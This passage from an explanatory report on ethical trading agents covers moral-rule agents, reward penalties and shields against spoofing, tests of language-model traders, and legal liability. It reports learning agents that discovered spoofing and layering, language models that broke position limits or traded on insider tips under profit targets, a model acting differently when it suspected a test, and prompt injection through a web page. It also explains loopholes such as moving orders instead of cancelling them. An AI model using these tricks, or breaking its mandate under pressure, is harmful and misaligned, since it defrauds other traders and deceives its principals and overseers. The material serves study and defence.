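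⟨∅, ⟨_, ¬fairness⟩, immoral⟩

⟨∅, ⟨_, ¬honesty⟩, immoral⟩

The sign ∅ means that the rule has no conditions. In any situation, whatever goes against fairness or honesty is immoral.

Suppose an agent with these rules holds 20,000 shares and has two desires, to hold 1,000 more and to see the asking price fall. Two exchanges offer the shares at 10.00, but the seller on one is another account belonging to the agent's principal.

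| Action | Possible | Desired | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 20,000 shares at 10.02 and 10.03, to cancel after buying at 9.97 | Yes | Yes | Immoral, because the agent plans to cancel |
| Tell other traders that a large holder is about to sell | Yes | Yes | Immoral, because no record supports it |
| Buy 1,000 shares at 10.00 from the principal's other account | Yes | Yes | Immoral, because the principal is on both sides |
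| Buy 1,000 shares at 10.00 on the other exchange | Yes | Yes | None |
| Do nothing | Yes | No | None |

No rule makes any of these actions moral, so none of them satisfies the agent's highest principle. Only the honest purchase satisfies the next principle, so it becomes the agent's intention. The agent pays 10,000 for shares it could have bought for 9,970 by layering.

The moral rules have this effect only because the principles exclude immoral actions. Cointe and colleagues also describe "hedonic" agents, which judge actions by a single principle, desirability. A hedonic agent with the same three rules would classify layering as immoral but could still choose it. Anyone checking an agent therefore has to read its principles and their order as well as its moral rules.

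### A plan that an examiner can read

The belief planned(cancel(o)) would be valuable evidence because an examiner could look for it in the agent's memory instead of inferring a plan to cancel from patterns of orders. Cointe and colleagues left simulated emotions out of the design so that people could check the agent's decisions afterwards by going through its reasoning. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018) note in *Ethics and autonomous agents* that JaCaMo, the software platform they used for their simulations, has a "mind observer" that displays agents' beliefs while an experiment runs.

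A neural network turns market data into an order through a very large number of multiplications and additions, and no single number in it is labelled as a plan to cancel. Researchers can search for patterns of activity that tend to precede cancellations, but they are still inferring the plan. A language model may write down a plan, but that plan may not be what determines its orders.

The entry is only as reliable as the program around it. A programmer could leave the cancellation out of the plan and add a separate routine that withdraws every sell order after a purchase. The agent would then layer the book without holding the forbidden belief. An examiner can rule this out, but only by the laborious work of tracing every part of the code that can send a cancellation. The rule against self-trading is easier to enforce, because a broker that knows who owns each account can check it from the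 orders alone, whatever kind of agent sent them.

A stored plan to cancel may not itself be the intent that the law requires. *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), the white paper of ETHICAA, the French research project behind much of this work, holds in its discussion of autonomous weapons that attributing an intention to software makes no sense, because intention is a matter of human responsibility. Even if that is right, the stored plan can still be strong evidence of what the program's designers meant it to do.

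### Agents that judge one another

An agent that can judge its own options can also judge what other agents do. Cointe and colleagues distinguish these judgments by how much the judge knows about the other agent. In a blind judgment, the judge uses only its own beliefs and rules. In a partly informed one, it replaces some of these with what it knows about the other agent, such as that agent's beliefs or moral rules. In a fully informed one, it repeats the other agent's whole reasoning.

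In one example, a simulated Robin Hood, who approves of giving to the poor, judges Little John for giving money to Peter. The only poor person Robin Hood knows is Paul, so in a blind judgment, which uses only his own beliefs, he finds the gift unethical. When he uses Little John's beliefs, under which Peter is poor and Paul is rich, he finds the same gift ethical.

Boissier and colleagues describe an extension in which agents use such judgments to decide whom to trust. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020), in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*, published a version of it. The judging agent checks whether each action it observes is one that it would have considered right, and calculates

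score = total weight of the actions that conform / total weight of all the actions it has judged

In the trading test, a score below 0.4 is "improper", a score from 0.4 up to 0.6 is "neutral", and any higher score is "congruent". The judge trusts an agent once its rating reaches a chosen threshold.

The weights are a moral choice too. Suppose an agent broke the rules in its first five trades and followed them in the next five. With equal weights, it scores 5/10 = 0.5 and is neutral. If the five recent trades count double, it scores 10/15 = 0.67 and is congruent. Boissier and colleagues suggest that an agent judging another can express forgiveness by giving recent conduct more weight, and tolerance by judging leniently until it has seen enough of the other's conduct.

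Moral rules can then refer to trust. Boissier and colleagues give the example that it is immoral to be dishonest towards an agent one trusts to be honest. This rule alone would be too weak. The draft duty of honesty applies to everyone, but this rule would let an agent lie to anyone it doesn't trust, including honest strangers.

The test used a simulated asset market with random traders and three groups of ethical agents, each group with its own values and moral rules. Agents that shared the same ethics kept similar scores, as expected, and most of the others' scores settled slowly at a level that reflected their behaviour. But some random traders had to trade particular assets, and the judge either never or always approved of those trades, so their scores stayed at exactly 0 or at a perfect 1, even though they had no ethics.

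This happens because the model compares actions with rules and, as Boissier and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't reason about other agents' intentions. An agent judging another can see that an order disappeared but not whether its owner had planned to withdraw it, so it can't apply the rule against planned cancellations. To judge whether another agent is layering, it would need a rule about patterns of orders, like the warning sign in the draft ban on manipulation.

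The judge also has to know who placed each order. The simulated market shows this, but many exchanges don't show traders' identities in the order book. The extension therefore suits supervisors who can see identities, and agents that deal with each other by name, such as a buyer choosing between suppliers. Cointe and colleagues likewise suggested that an authority could use such judgments to monitor a market, or that a hedge fund could use them to choose its trading partners.

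### Conflicts, exceptions and the cost of obeying

Ordering the principles resolves many conflicts between rules, but not all. Suppose an agent has told a supplier that its offer to buy will stand until noon, and at eleven the principal runs out of money. The agent must either break its word by withdrawing the offer or keep offering money the principal doesn't have. If the rules make both immoral, neither option passes any of the three principles from the simulation, so the agent does nothing and the offer stays open.

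Cointe and colleagues mention a further principle that could break the deadlock, under which the agent picks the most profitable of the actions that violate the fewest rules. Here each option violates one rule, so the agent would choose by profit, even though withdrawing promptly is the lesser wrong. To choose the lesser wrong, the agent would need a measure of how serious each violation is, and Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of rightness.

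Exceptions cause more trouble in ordinary trading. The rule against planned cancellations would stop a market maker from posting copies of an order on several exchanges. Adding a rule that such copies are moral wouldn't help, because the orders would then be both moral and immoral, like trades in EDF, and every principle would still exclude them. Instead, someone has to think of each exception in advance and write it into the condition of the ban, for instance by adding the belief that the order is not a copy.

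The same rule has gaps that a manipulator could use. On exchanges that let traders change the price of a waiting order, the layering agent could move its sell orders from 10.02 to 15.00 instead of cancelling them. This would remove the false supply just as quickly, but the rule covers only cancellation.

None of the three rules would stop Mizuta's agent either, because its orders were real, it traded with others and it made no statements. Stopping it requires the profit-source test, which is easy to write as another value support:

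⟨⟨post(o), {Bel(needsImpact(o))}⟩, ¬fairness⟩

It is unfair to post an order that is worthwhile only if it moves a price. Writing this ban as an explicit rule makes it readable, but doesn't improve the estimate of price impact that the agent uses to judge whether an order is of this kind.

Cointe and colleagues object to building fixed constraints into an agent, because the agent then behaves ethically only in situations that its designers foresaw. The slides for their trading paper, *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016), list as an advantage of reasoning that an agent can work out what to do in an unexpected situation. This advantage is limited. A general rule against unfairness covers shares and exchanges that didn't exist when it was written, but it covers a new trick only if one of the value supports already describes that trick as unfair. ETHICAA's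 white paper describes the values coded in a machine as simplifications of the philosophical ideas, and warns that an application that models ethics still needs review by an ethics committee.

Nobody has measured how much such rules cost in returns. Cointe and colleagues left this question open, along with the effect that a large population of ethical agents would have on a market. Their simulation couldn't have measured the cost because it used only two ethical agents, random starting portfolios and a very simple strategy. They also set aside the speed of the strategy, which matters a great deal to a market maker but hardly at all to a pension fund. A useful test would run the same agent many times with and without the rules. It should count the profit lost from manipulation separately from the profit lost on honest trades that the rules block by mistake, since a principal who adopts the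 rules has agreed to give up only the manipulative profit.

### Using the rules to train other agents

Later researchers have used explicit rules to train learning agents. In *Approche multi-agent combinant raisonnement et apprentissage pour un comportement éthique*, Chaput, Duval, Boissier and colleagues (2021) put the rules in separate judging agents, which evaluate what the learning agents do. According to EthicsAI's *Publications*, the judges are logic-based programs whose verdicts serve as the learners' rewards. In a simulated electricity network, the learners came to comply with the judges' rules and adapted when those rules changed.

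This keeps the rules in a form that people can read and revise, and different judges can represent different values. But people can no longer read the learner's plans, so they have to test whether it complies. The judges would also reward any trick that their rules fail to describe, such as moving an order to 15.00 instead of cancelling it. The experiments concerned energy distribution, so it is unknown how traders would respond to such judges.

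Other work addresses sequences of actions, such as the steps of layering. Stojanovski, in *Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents*, rates logic-based models, including Cointe and colleagues', as strong on moral values but weak on sequences of decisions under uncertainty. Stojanovski instead builds moral values into Markov decision processes, which describe how each action changes the likely situations that follow. In such a model, an agent could in principle judge the false sell orders together with the purchase they set up and the cancellation that follows.

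## Training, instructing and testing agents that learn

People can influence an agent that learns through the rewards it gets in training, limits that separate software enforces or, if it is a language model, instructions. AFM's *AI in capital markets balancing innovation and integrity*, a 2026 report by the Dutch markets regulator, concludes that market integrity depends on choices people build into AI systems, especially their objectives and constraints. But nobody can write a ban on spoofing into a table of Q-values or the weights of a neural network. None of the available methods gives an examiner a plan to read, so the examiner has to test what the agent does.

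### Penalties and ceilings

Suppose a program gives each of an agent's purchases a manipulation score between 0 and 1. The designer could train the agent to earn as much as possible while keeping its average score under a ceiling:

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

Here r is the profit from a purchase, c is its manipulation score, d is the ceiling, and E again stands for an expected value. A common way to train such an agent is to put a price on manipulation. Instead of r, the agent receives

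r − λc

so each full point of score costs it λ.

In the earlier example, the layering agent earns 20 by buying 1,000 shares honestly and reselling them, or 50 by layering the order book first. Suppose the honest purchase scores 0 and layering scores 0.8.

| Penalty λ | Reward for buying honestly | Reward for layering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 34 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 |

Layering still pays better than an honest purchase when the penalty λ is 20, even though that equals the whole profit from the honest purchase. The agent has reason to stop only when λ exceeds 30 / 0.8 = 37.5. If it traded ten times as many shares at the same prices, layering would gain it an extra 300, and λ would have to exceed 375. A penalty that worked in tests with small orders can therefore fail once the principal gives the agent more money.

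The training program can adjust λ automatically, raising it while the average score is above the ceiling and lowering it otherwise. But a ceiling on an average permits some manipulation. With d = 0.04, the agent may layer before one purchase in 20, and it will earn most by picking the purchases where layering saves the most. Setting d to 0 doesn't solve this if the program occasionally gives an honest purchase a score of 0.01, because the agent could then comply only by not trading. Ceilings suit things that are harmless in small amounts, such as messages to an exchange, but to forbid a practice outright, the principal needs a control that blocks it.

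### A trader that learned to spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tried to discourage a profit-seeking trader from spoofing without a formula defining spoofing. The experiment used a simulated market with 1,010 other traders, ten of them fast programs that predicted price moves from the order book. A hand-written spoofer bought shares, posted bids just below the best bid until others raised the price, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids.

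Byrd recorded what every trader did, cut the records into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, and trained a neural network to recognise the sequences that came from the spoofer. For each action, the network needed only the type (order or cancellation) and the side (buy or sell). On sequences outside its training data, it missed one of the spoofer's and wrongly flagged 36 from other traders.

A Q-learning agent then took the spoofer's place, rewarded only for profit after trading costs. It earned an average of $405 a day when it could not cancel orders. When it could post and cancel bids, it learned to spoof and earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its bids.

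Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser to prevent this. Reward shaping reduces the reward that the agent gets for closing a profitable position:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

where Θ is the recogniser's score for the agent's last 20 actions. In the layering example, a score of 0.8 would turn a profit of 50 into 10, which is less than the 20 from an honest purchase. The deduction grows with the profit, so a larger order doesn't escape it as it would escape a fixed penalty.

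Action reranking leaves the rewards alone and changes how the agent chooses. Before each step, the recogniser scores the agent's recent history with each possible next action added to it. The agent then picks an action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q × (1 − Θ))

Suppose a false bid has a Q-value of 3 and an honest alternative has a Q-value of 2. Without the recogniser, the agent picks the false bid 73% of the time. If the recogniser gives the false bid a score of 0.9 and the alternative 0, that falls to 15%. Even a score of 1 would leave a 12% chance of the false bid, so reranking makes spoofing less common but doesn't rule it out.

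Both methods lowered the recogniser's scores sharply:

| Agent | Average recogniser score | Agent's average daily profit | Average daily result of the fast traders, leaving out the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Free to cancel, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

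Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof. The recogniser's scores alone don't establish that the agents avoided spoofing, because the same recogniser also guided them.

Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the recogniser detects. A low score therefore means only that the agents avoided the patterns it can detect.

The other traders' losses are a further reason for doubt. The fast traders lost nearly 50 times as much against a guided agent as against the agent that couldn't cancel, and the guided agents earned about 50 times as much as that agent. Some of this profit may be honest, because the guided agents could post a bid and wait for a better price, which the restricted agent couldn't. But the fast traders were also the main victims of spoofing in this market. Running the guided agents again where nobody reacts to their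 bids would show how much of their profit depended on moving the price.

The reward-shaping penalty may also have been too small. At an average score of 0.755, the unguided agent's $61,764 would still have counted as roughly $15,000, many times what the restricted agent earned.

### When several agents share a plan

Warlick (2024), in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, extended the experiment with a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. It can therefore use exact prices, whereas Byrd's agent had only a few yes-or-no conditions. It too learned to spoof when it could post and cancel orders, but it often found profitable strategies without spoofing. Warlick suggests that it was better at inferring hidden features of the market, such as the market maker's habits. If so, a more capable learner may have more ways to make money honestly, though Warlick's short summary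 doesn't give how often each outcome occurred.

Warlick also considered agents that share their plans and reach the exchange through different connections. One agent could post false bids while another sells, and each agent's record would look innocent on its own. An outside examiner would have to test combinations of connections, and 1,000 connections can form about 166 million groups of three.

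The firm that runs the agents has a much easier task, because it knows which agents are its own and can give the recogniser all their orders as one sequence. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose this kind of oversight in *The Agentic Regulator*. In their design, firm-wide software combines records from all the firm's models, while a separate module beside each model enforces limits within milliseconds.

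### Limits that separate software enforces

Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, trained an agent to sell a large block of shares across several simulated exchanges. At each step, typically a minute, the agent chose how many shares to sell on each exchange and the lowest price it would accept. It had to keep to three limits:

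- It could sell no more than a set share of each exchange's trading volume, for example 10%.
- It could not accept a price more than a small percentage below the best bid, for example 0.5%.
- It could never have a buy order and a sell order that might trade with each other.

During training, the agent lost $0.005 for each unit it tried to go over a limit. Suppose an exchange trades 20,000 shares in a minute, which limits the agent to selling 2,000, but it tries to sell 3,000. The penalty is $5. If selling the extra 1,000 shares immediately saves a cent per share, the agent gains $10, so the penalty is too low to deter it.

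Borjigin and He combine the penalty with a program they call a shield, which checks each order before it reaches the exchange and changes any forbidden order to the nearest permitted one, in this case 2,000 shares. The agent still receives the penalty for the forbidden order, which gives it an incentive to learn the limits.

Borjigin and He report that the agent committed no violations and had lower trading costs than standard schedules that spread sales evenly over time or in proportion to volume. The shield corrects every order, so the absence of violations follows almost directly from the design. That result also depends on the shield's estimate of volume, which comes from recent trading. If the shield estimates that 20,000 shares will trade and only 12,000 do, the agent's 2,000 shares are 17% of the total instead of 10%. The agent could only sell, so the experiment did not test the limit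 on self-trading.

These limits would not stop layering by an agent that could also buy. The price limit prevents sales that are too cheap, but the layering agent offers its shares above the market price, and on a busy exchange the volume limit would permit a large offer. A shield can block an order only on the basis of what it can calculate before the order goes out. To block layering, it would need a recogniser or an estimate of price impact, and errors in either would lead to errors in what it blocks.

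Borjigin and He add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets an outsider verify, without seeing the orders, that every order met the limits. This would help a firm keep its strategy secret, but it doesn't show that the limits were adequate. A log of the orders that the shield changed would also be useful, because an agent that attempts 500 self-trades a day needs retraining even if none of them goes through.

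### Telling a language model how to trade

A principal who rents a language model usually can't retrain it and has to rely on instructions and outside limits. Breaking an instruction doesn't automatically reduce the agent's profit. Whether the agent follows an instruction depends on the model's earlier training and on the rest of the prompt, including any profit target.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight language models on 828 cases in which an agent used software tools to trade, set wages, advise clients or do similar work. They wrote the cases in three matched versions with the same task and rule. In the first, the user asked the agent to break the rule; in the second, a manager, client or counterparty pressed it to do so; and in the third, the agent had only a performance target.

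Overall, between 8.5% and 40.6% of each model's actions broke a rule. For six of the eight models, an explicit request led to more violations than a return target alone. The limit on position size was an exception. With only a return target, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two more did so in over 30%. When the user asked them to exceed it, none of the eight complied.

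This may be because a request to exceed a limit draws the agent's attention to the limit, while a return target draws it to returns. Stronger models than those tested were available by late 2026, so current rates may be lower. Even so, it seems wise to put each limit next to the target and say which has priority. For example, a principal could tell an agent to aim for a return of 8%, never hold more than a tenth of the account in one share, and report a missed target rather than exceed that limit.

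Compliance with specific instructions is also easier to check. An agent told to "trade ethically" has to decide for itself whether it may offer 20,000 shares at 10.02. If the agent is instead given the draft ban on manipulation, an examiner can compare its conduct with the ban's clauses.

Pressure can also build over time. Ling and colleagues ran agents with a memory for 30 periods and kept raising their performance targets, while matched agents kept the original target. Some agents that obeyed the rules at first began to break them as the target rose. An agent that follows an instruction in a short test may therefore stop following it after a bad quarter.

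*Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models acted very differently when the same ethical dilemma was presented with trivial changes. A principal who rewords a tested instruction, even slightly, should test it again.

### Judging a case and acting well

Some research, including *Evaluating the Ethical Judgment of Large Language Models in Financial Market Abuse Cases*, examines whether models can tell right from wrong. Testing this is an easy way to reject unsuitable models, because a model that can't recognise layering in a written case is unlikely to avoid it reliably. But a model that passes may still trade unethically, so passing doesn't replace the other measures in this section.

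An agent given a written case can tell that there is something to judge, and the case usually includes the facts that matter. When trading, the agent has to notice the problem on its own, among prices and messages, while pursuing a target. It may never face a single decision that looks like layering, because each step can have a plausible reason. For example, it might offer shares because it expects the price to fall, buy a minute later because the price has fallen, and then cancel the offer because it no longer wants to sell.

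An agent can also break a rule that it recognises. In the insider-tip experiment, GPT-4 often made such trades even though it recognised that management disapproved of them. Ling and colleagues' position-limit cases are less clear, since the models may have overlooked the limit. But anyone who tested those models only by asking them to exceed the limit would have judged them safe.

### Keeping to a trading mandate

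A trading mandate is the strategy and limits that a principal gives an agent. Studies of whether agents follow their mandates examine the agents' conduct directly.

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,627 crypto positions that four agents opened and closed between February and August 2026. About 18% involved real orders, and the rest were simulations at live prices. For each position, the agent declared a stop, the price at which it would close the position to limit its loss. The agents kept 97.5% of their total losses within the declared stops, and respected a limit of five open positions in 23 of 24 runs. One agent also followed its rules closely but lost money on average.

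Naja and colleagues work for Hygentra, the company that runs the agents and wants to sell this kind of trading. The results also don't show how disciplined the agents were on their own, because separate software executed their entries and exits. Between 13 and 25 August, a configuration setting switched off that software's automatic stops. The study is better evidence about agents combined with an enforcement system than about how well a language model follows instructions on its own.

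Qu and Chen (2026), in *CLQT*, also favour examining an agent's process over ranking it by its return in one period. Their benchmark for agents that manage portfolios covers trading costs and consistency with a strategy. The process matters because an agent can break its mandate and still report a good return through luck.

Mandates like these mainly protect the principal. An agent could respect every stop, hold no more than five positions, and still layer the order book with orders it intends to cancel before each purchase. Following the mandate is evidence of honest trading only if the mandate includes rules on how the agent treats other traders.

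### A test procedure

A test should cover the whole system that will trade, including its instructions and any shield. It could work like this:

1. The examiner gives the agent a lawful task that it can complete honestly, such as buying 1,000 shares before the close.
2. The agent performs the task in pairs of markets that differ only in whether cheating could pay.
3. The examiner counts breaches of each rule, in orders and in messages, and separately counts the runs in which the agent did nothing.
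4. The examiner repeats the tasks without the controls and counts the legitimate trades that the controls prevented.
5. The examiner varies the wording and the pressure, and repeats the test whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

How the examiner should compare markets depends on what the agent can see. If the agent can see an inside tip, the examiner can count its purchases with and without the tip, as in the earlier check on stated reasons. Layering is harder to test for, because the agent can't tell whether other traders will react to its sell orders until it has posted them. A trained agent may therefore post them both in a market where traders react and in one where they don't, so the examiner should compare what the orders earn in each.

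Suppose an agent posts and cancels large sell orders in 90 of 300 runs in each of two markets. It saves 30 each time, or 2,700 in total, in the market where other traders react to the orders, and nothing in the market where they don't. Because the savings depend on those reactions, the orders fail the profit-source test, whatever reasons the agent gives.

The examiner shouldn't count breaches with the same recogniser that guided the agent's training, and Byrd's results illustrate why. *TradeGauntlet* points out that an absence of alerts doesn't establish compliance, because an alert system covers only the conduct it can detect. People should also read the messages. Ling and colleagues used a language model to judge misleading wording and compared its judgements with people's on 92 decisions. The model and the people agreed in 89% of cases overall but in only 77% of cases of understatement,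 where the model tended to miss violations.

Testers should count runs in which an agent takes no action separately, because including them can make the agent look safer than it is. If an agent does nothing in 270 of 300 runs and breaks a rule in six of the other 30, it breaks a rule in 2% of all runs but in 20% of those where it acts. For this reason, Ling and colleagues use the rate among runs where the agent acts.

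Counting lost trades helps detect controls that work by preventing legitimate business. If an agent completes 285 of 300 honest purchases without controls and 255 with them, the controls have prevented 30 legitimate trades, or about 11% of those it would otherwise have completed. The tasks should include honest conduct that looks suspicious, such as posting copies of an order on several exchanges or cancelling an order after bad news, because crude controls are most likely to block such conduct.

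### How much 300 clean runs establish

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without a breach. If its true breach rate were 1% per run, the probability of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a true rate of about 1%. More generally, the highest rate p that remains plausible after n clean runs satisfies

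(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. A single breach in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A rate of 1% is high for an agent that trades often. If each run represents one purchase and the agent makes 200 purchases a day, it could commit two breaches a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a breach, and at that rate the agent could still commit one every five days.

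The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the examiner uses only 30 market histories and runs the agent ten times on each, the agent may do almost the same thing in all ten runs. In the worst case, there are only 30 independent results and the limit rises to about 9.5%. The calculation also assumes the examiner notices every breach. If the examiner catches only 80% of them, 300 clean runs leave a limit of about 1.2%.

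The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. A language model may also behave differently if it suspects that the market is a simulation, as Claude Fable 5 did in the vending tests. Kurshan and colleagues argue that validating a system once before launch is inadequate if it keeps learning, and they recommend continuous monitoring. A principal could start the agent with a small account and have an examiner review all its decisions. At 200 decisions a day, the examiner would review 3,000 in 15 trading days, though decisions made on the same day are unlikely to be fully independent.

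## Who answers for what an agent does in the market

An agent can complete 300 test runs without a breach and still learn to layer the order book a month after it starts trading. Much of the law on manipulation requires proof that a person intended it, and here nobody did. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called such cases a responsibility gap. He argued that we can't fairly hold people responsible for what a learning machine does if they couldn't predict or control it, and that the machine can't bear the responsibility either.

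His argument is strongest for blame and punishment. People can owe money without being to blame, like someone who has to return a bank transfer that arrived by mistake. A firm can also have a duty to explain what its agent did, to improve its controls or to withdraw the agent. These duties need not all fall on the same party or require the same proof.

### How prosecutors proved what Coscia intended

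In November 2015 an American jury convicted Michael Coscia, the futures trader whose program used false sell orders to buy 17 contracts. It was the first criminal conviction under the 2010 spoofing ban. The program had placed the orders, so prosecutors had to show what Coscia had meant it to do.

At Coscia's trial, the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The design fitted that request, because the program withdrew its large orders within a fraction of a second, and also whenever somebody began to fill them. A trader who wanted the trade would have welcomed a partial fill. Trading records showed that on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. He received a three-year prison sentence, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017.

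If an agent learns its own strategy, the trading records are the only evidence left, and they don't show what its owner wanted. A language-model agent may also have written down a plan, but its owner may never have read it.

Azzutti and Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that rules based on intent and causation may stop working for autonomous agents whose decisions nobody can fully explain. Causation seems easier to establish than intent. An examiner can test in paired markets whether the agent's orders caused the price to fall, but no similar experiment can find an intention if nobody had one.

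Intent becomes relevant again once the owner learns of the false orders. An owner who leaves the agent running after a warning from the exchange has chosen to let the layering continue. A law that punishes only intentional manipulation therefore gives owners a reason not to check closely what their agents are doing.

### Four kinds of involvement

Azzutti distinguishes four scenarios by how involved people are. In the first, people consciously misuse an algorithm. Coscia's case belongs here, and existing law handled it well.

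Sometimes the harm is an unintended consequence of how people built or ran the system. Nobody accused Knight Capital of manipulation over the bad orders its faulty software sent, but the SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013 for inadequate controls under the Market Access Rule. The SEC did not need to prove that anyone at Knight had intended the orders, only that the firm lacked the required safeguards.

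An agent can also be the victim of manipulation. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, probably in part because trading programs sold in response. A language-model agent is open to more direct attacks, such as a web page with hidden instructions to buy a certain share. Whoever planted the instructions is the manipulator, but the agent's owner may still have to explain to customers why the agent was so easy to fool.

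The remaining scenario is autonomous misconduct, in which the agent finds the manipulative strategy itself. Outsiders can find this hard to distinguish from conscious misuse. An owner who has read Byrd's and Mizuta's experiments could give an agent a high profit target, let it train in a market where prices respond to its orders, and hope that it learns to manipulate them. The agent's orders would look the same as if its owner had tried to prevent manipulation.

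### A careful owner under five rules

Suppose a firm trains an agent to buy shares cheaply and tests it in good faith. In the firm's simulator, other traders respond only to orders at the best prices, so the agent gains nothing by offering shares at 10.02 and 10.03, and it passes the test. Real traders also respond to orders further from the best prices. The agent keeps learning after launch, discovers this, and starts layering the book 200 times a day, saving 30 each time. After 15 trading days an exchange warns the firm, which stops the agent at once, but the agent has already gained 90,000.

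| Basis of liability | What it asks of the firm | Result for this firm | What it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not to manipulate knowingly | Not liable | Deliberate manipulation |
| Recklessness | Not to ignore a serious risk it knows about | Not liable | Launching an agent despite clear warning signs |
| Negligence | To take reasonable care | Liable if a reasonable firm would have prevented or stopped the layering sooner | Careless testing and monitoring |
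| Strict liability | To pay for the harm, whatever care it took | Pays | Careless use, and use that isn't worth the risk to others |
| Ban based on effect | To send no misleading orders | In breach from the first day | Depends on the penalty |

A Singapore case shows how courts can attribute knowledge to a program's owner. In 2017, after a fault on the Quoine exchange, a trading program owned by the firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, since the program only did what he had written. He had not known that anyone would trade at those prices by mistake, so the contracts stood. A court that took the same approach to the layering agent would find no guilty knowledge, because nobody wrote the agent's strategy.

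The law can hold employers responsible for what their employees know. JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million in 2020, largely over spoofing by its traders, and US futures law treats the acts of people working for a firm as the firm's own. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposed in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law likewise treat a company's algorithms as part of its mind. This would work best for a language-model agent that has written out a plan to mislead, since a Q-learning agent may have nothing comparable to attribute to the company.

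Recklessness covers more conduct than intent does, and the CFTC has a general rule against reckless manipulation alongside its narrower spoofing ban. But a firm that tested its agent honestly and saw no warning signs has not consciously ignored a risk. A firm might be reckless if its agent had layered orders in 20 of 300 test runs.

Negligence depends on what precautions would have been worth taking. Suppose the agent had a 10% chance each year of learning to layer, and daily checks costing 5,000 a year would have stopped it after one day instead of 15, preventing losses of 84,000. The checks would then have saved an average of 8,400 a year, more than they would have cost, so the firm was negligent if it left them out. It would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem, because researchers have published experiments in which learning agents discovered spoofing.

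If the firm did run the checks, it isn't negligent, and whoever lost the remaining 6,000 gets nothing. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that a negligence rule also affects how much people engage in a risky activity. A careful firm imposes an average loss of 600 a year on others but doesn't have to pay it. If the learning agent earns 400 a year more than a scripted one that can't layer, the firm will choose the learning agent, even though others lose more than the firm gains. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay the 600 and would choose the scripted agent.

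Strict liability has problems too. A hobbyist with $10,000 in an account can't pay for much harm, so the rule would need compulsory insurance or a broker's guarantee. It is also unclear which losses should count. Suppose each time the agent bought its 1,000 shares at 9.97, other people sold 4,000 more at that price to buyers who knew nothing about the scheme. All the sellers together lost 150, five times what the agent gained. If all those losses counted, the firm would owe 450,000 over 15 days for a profit of 90,000. Most of what the sellers lost went to lucky buyers, so making the firm pay all of it would exaggerate the damage to the market as a whole.

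Under a ban based on effect, whether a firm broke the rules depends on what its trading did, and the consequences are decided separately. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Coscia $903,176 in 2013 under a civil ban that required no proof of intent. EU law also lets regulators fine firms for misleading orders without proving intent, but they must consider how responsible the firm was, how much it gained and whether it cooperated. EU countries must criminalise serious, intentional manipulation but need not criminalise other cases. Azzutti proposes extending this approach with a definition of manipulation centred on harm and several layers of criminal and administrative liability.

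The fairest result for the careful firm seems to be a finding that it broke the rules and an order to give up the 90,000. It has no good claim to keep money it made from false orders, however innocently. A fine should depend on whether the firm's precautions were reasonable, and a prison sentence on what the person charged knew. Repayment alone would hardly deter a deliberate manipulator. If regulators catch one scheme in four, a manipulator who makes 6,000 a day from layering and only has to repay it when caught keeps an average of 4,500 a day.

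### Developer, broker, deployer and customer

It is easier to trace the money than to establish who is at fault. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016. One function kept Sarao's orders at the back of the queue, where they were less likely to trade. Prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding the spoofing. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. If it is that hard to convict someone who built a tool for one spoofer, it will be much harder to convict the developer of a general-purpose model that millions of people use.

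Retail trading agents involve more parties. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* notes that lawmakers intervened less than a month after Robinhood opened accounts to customers' agents. On 23 June 2026, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They pointed out that brokers warn of "significant risk" in their disclosures and disclaim any control, supervision, monitoring or auditing of the agents. The brokers also might not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable for the customer.

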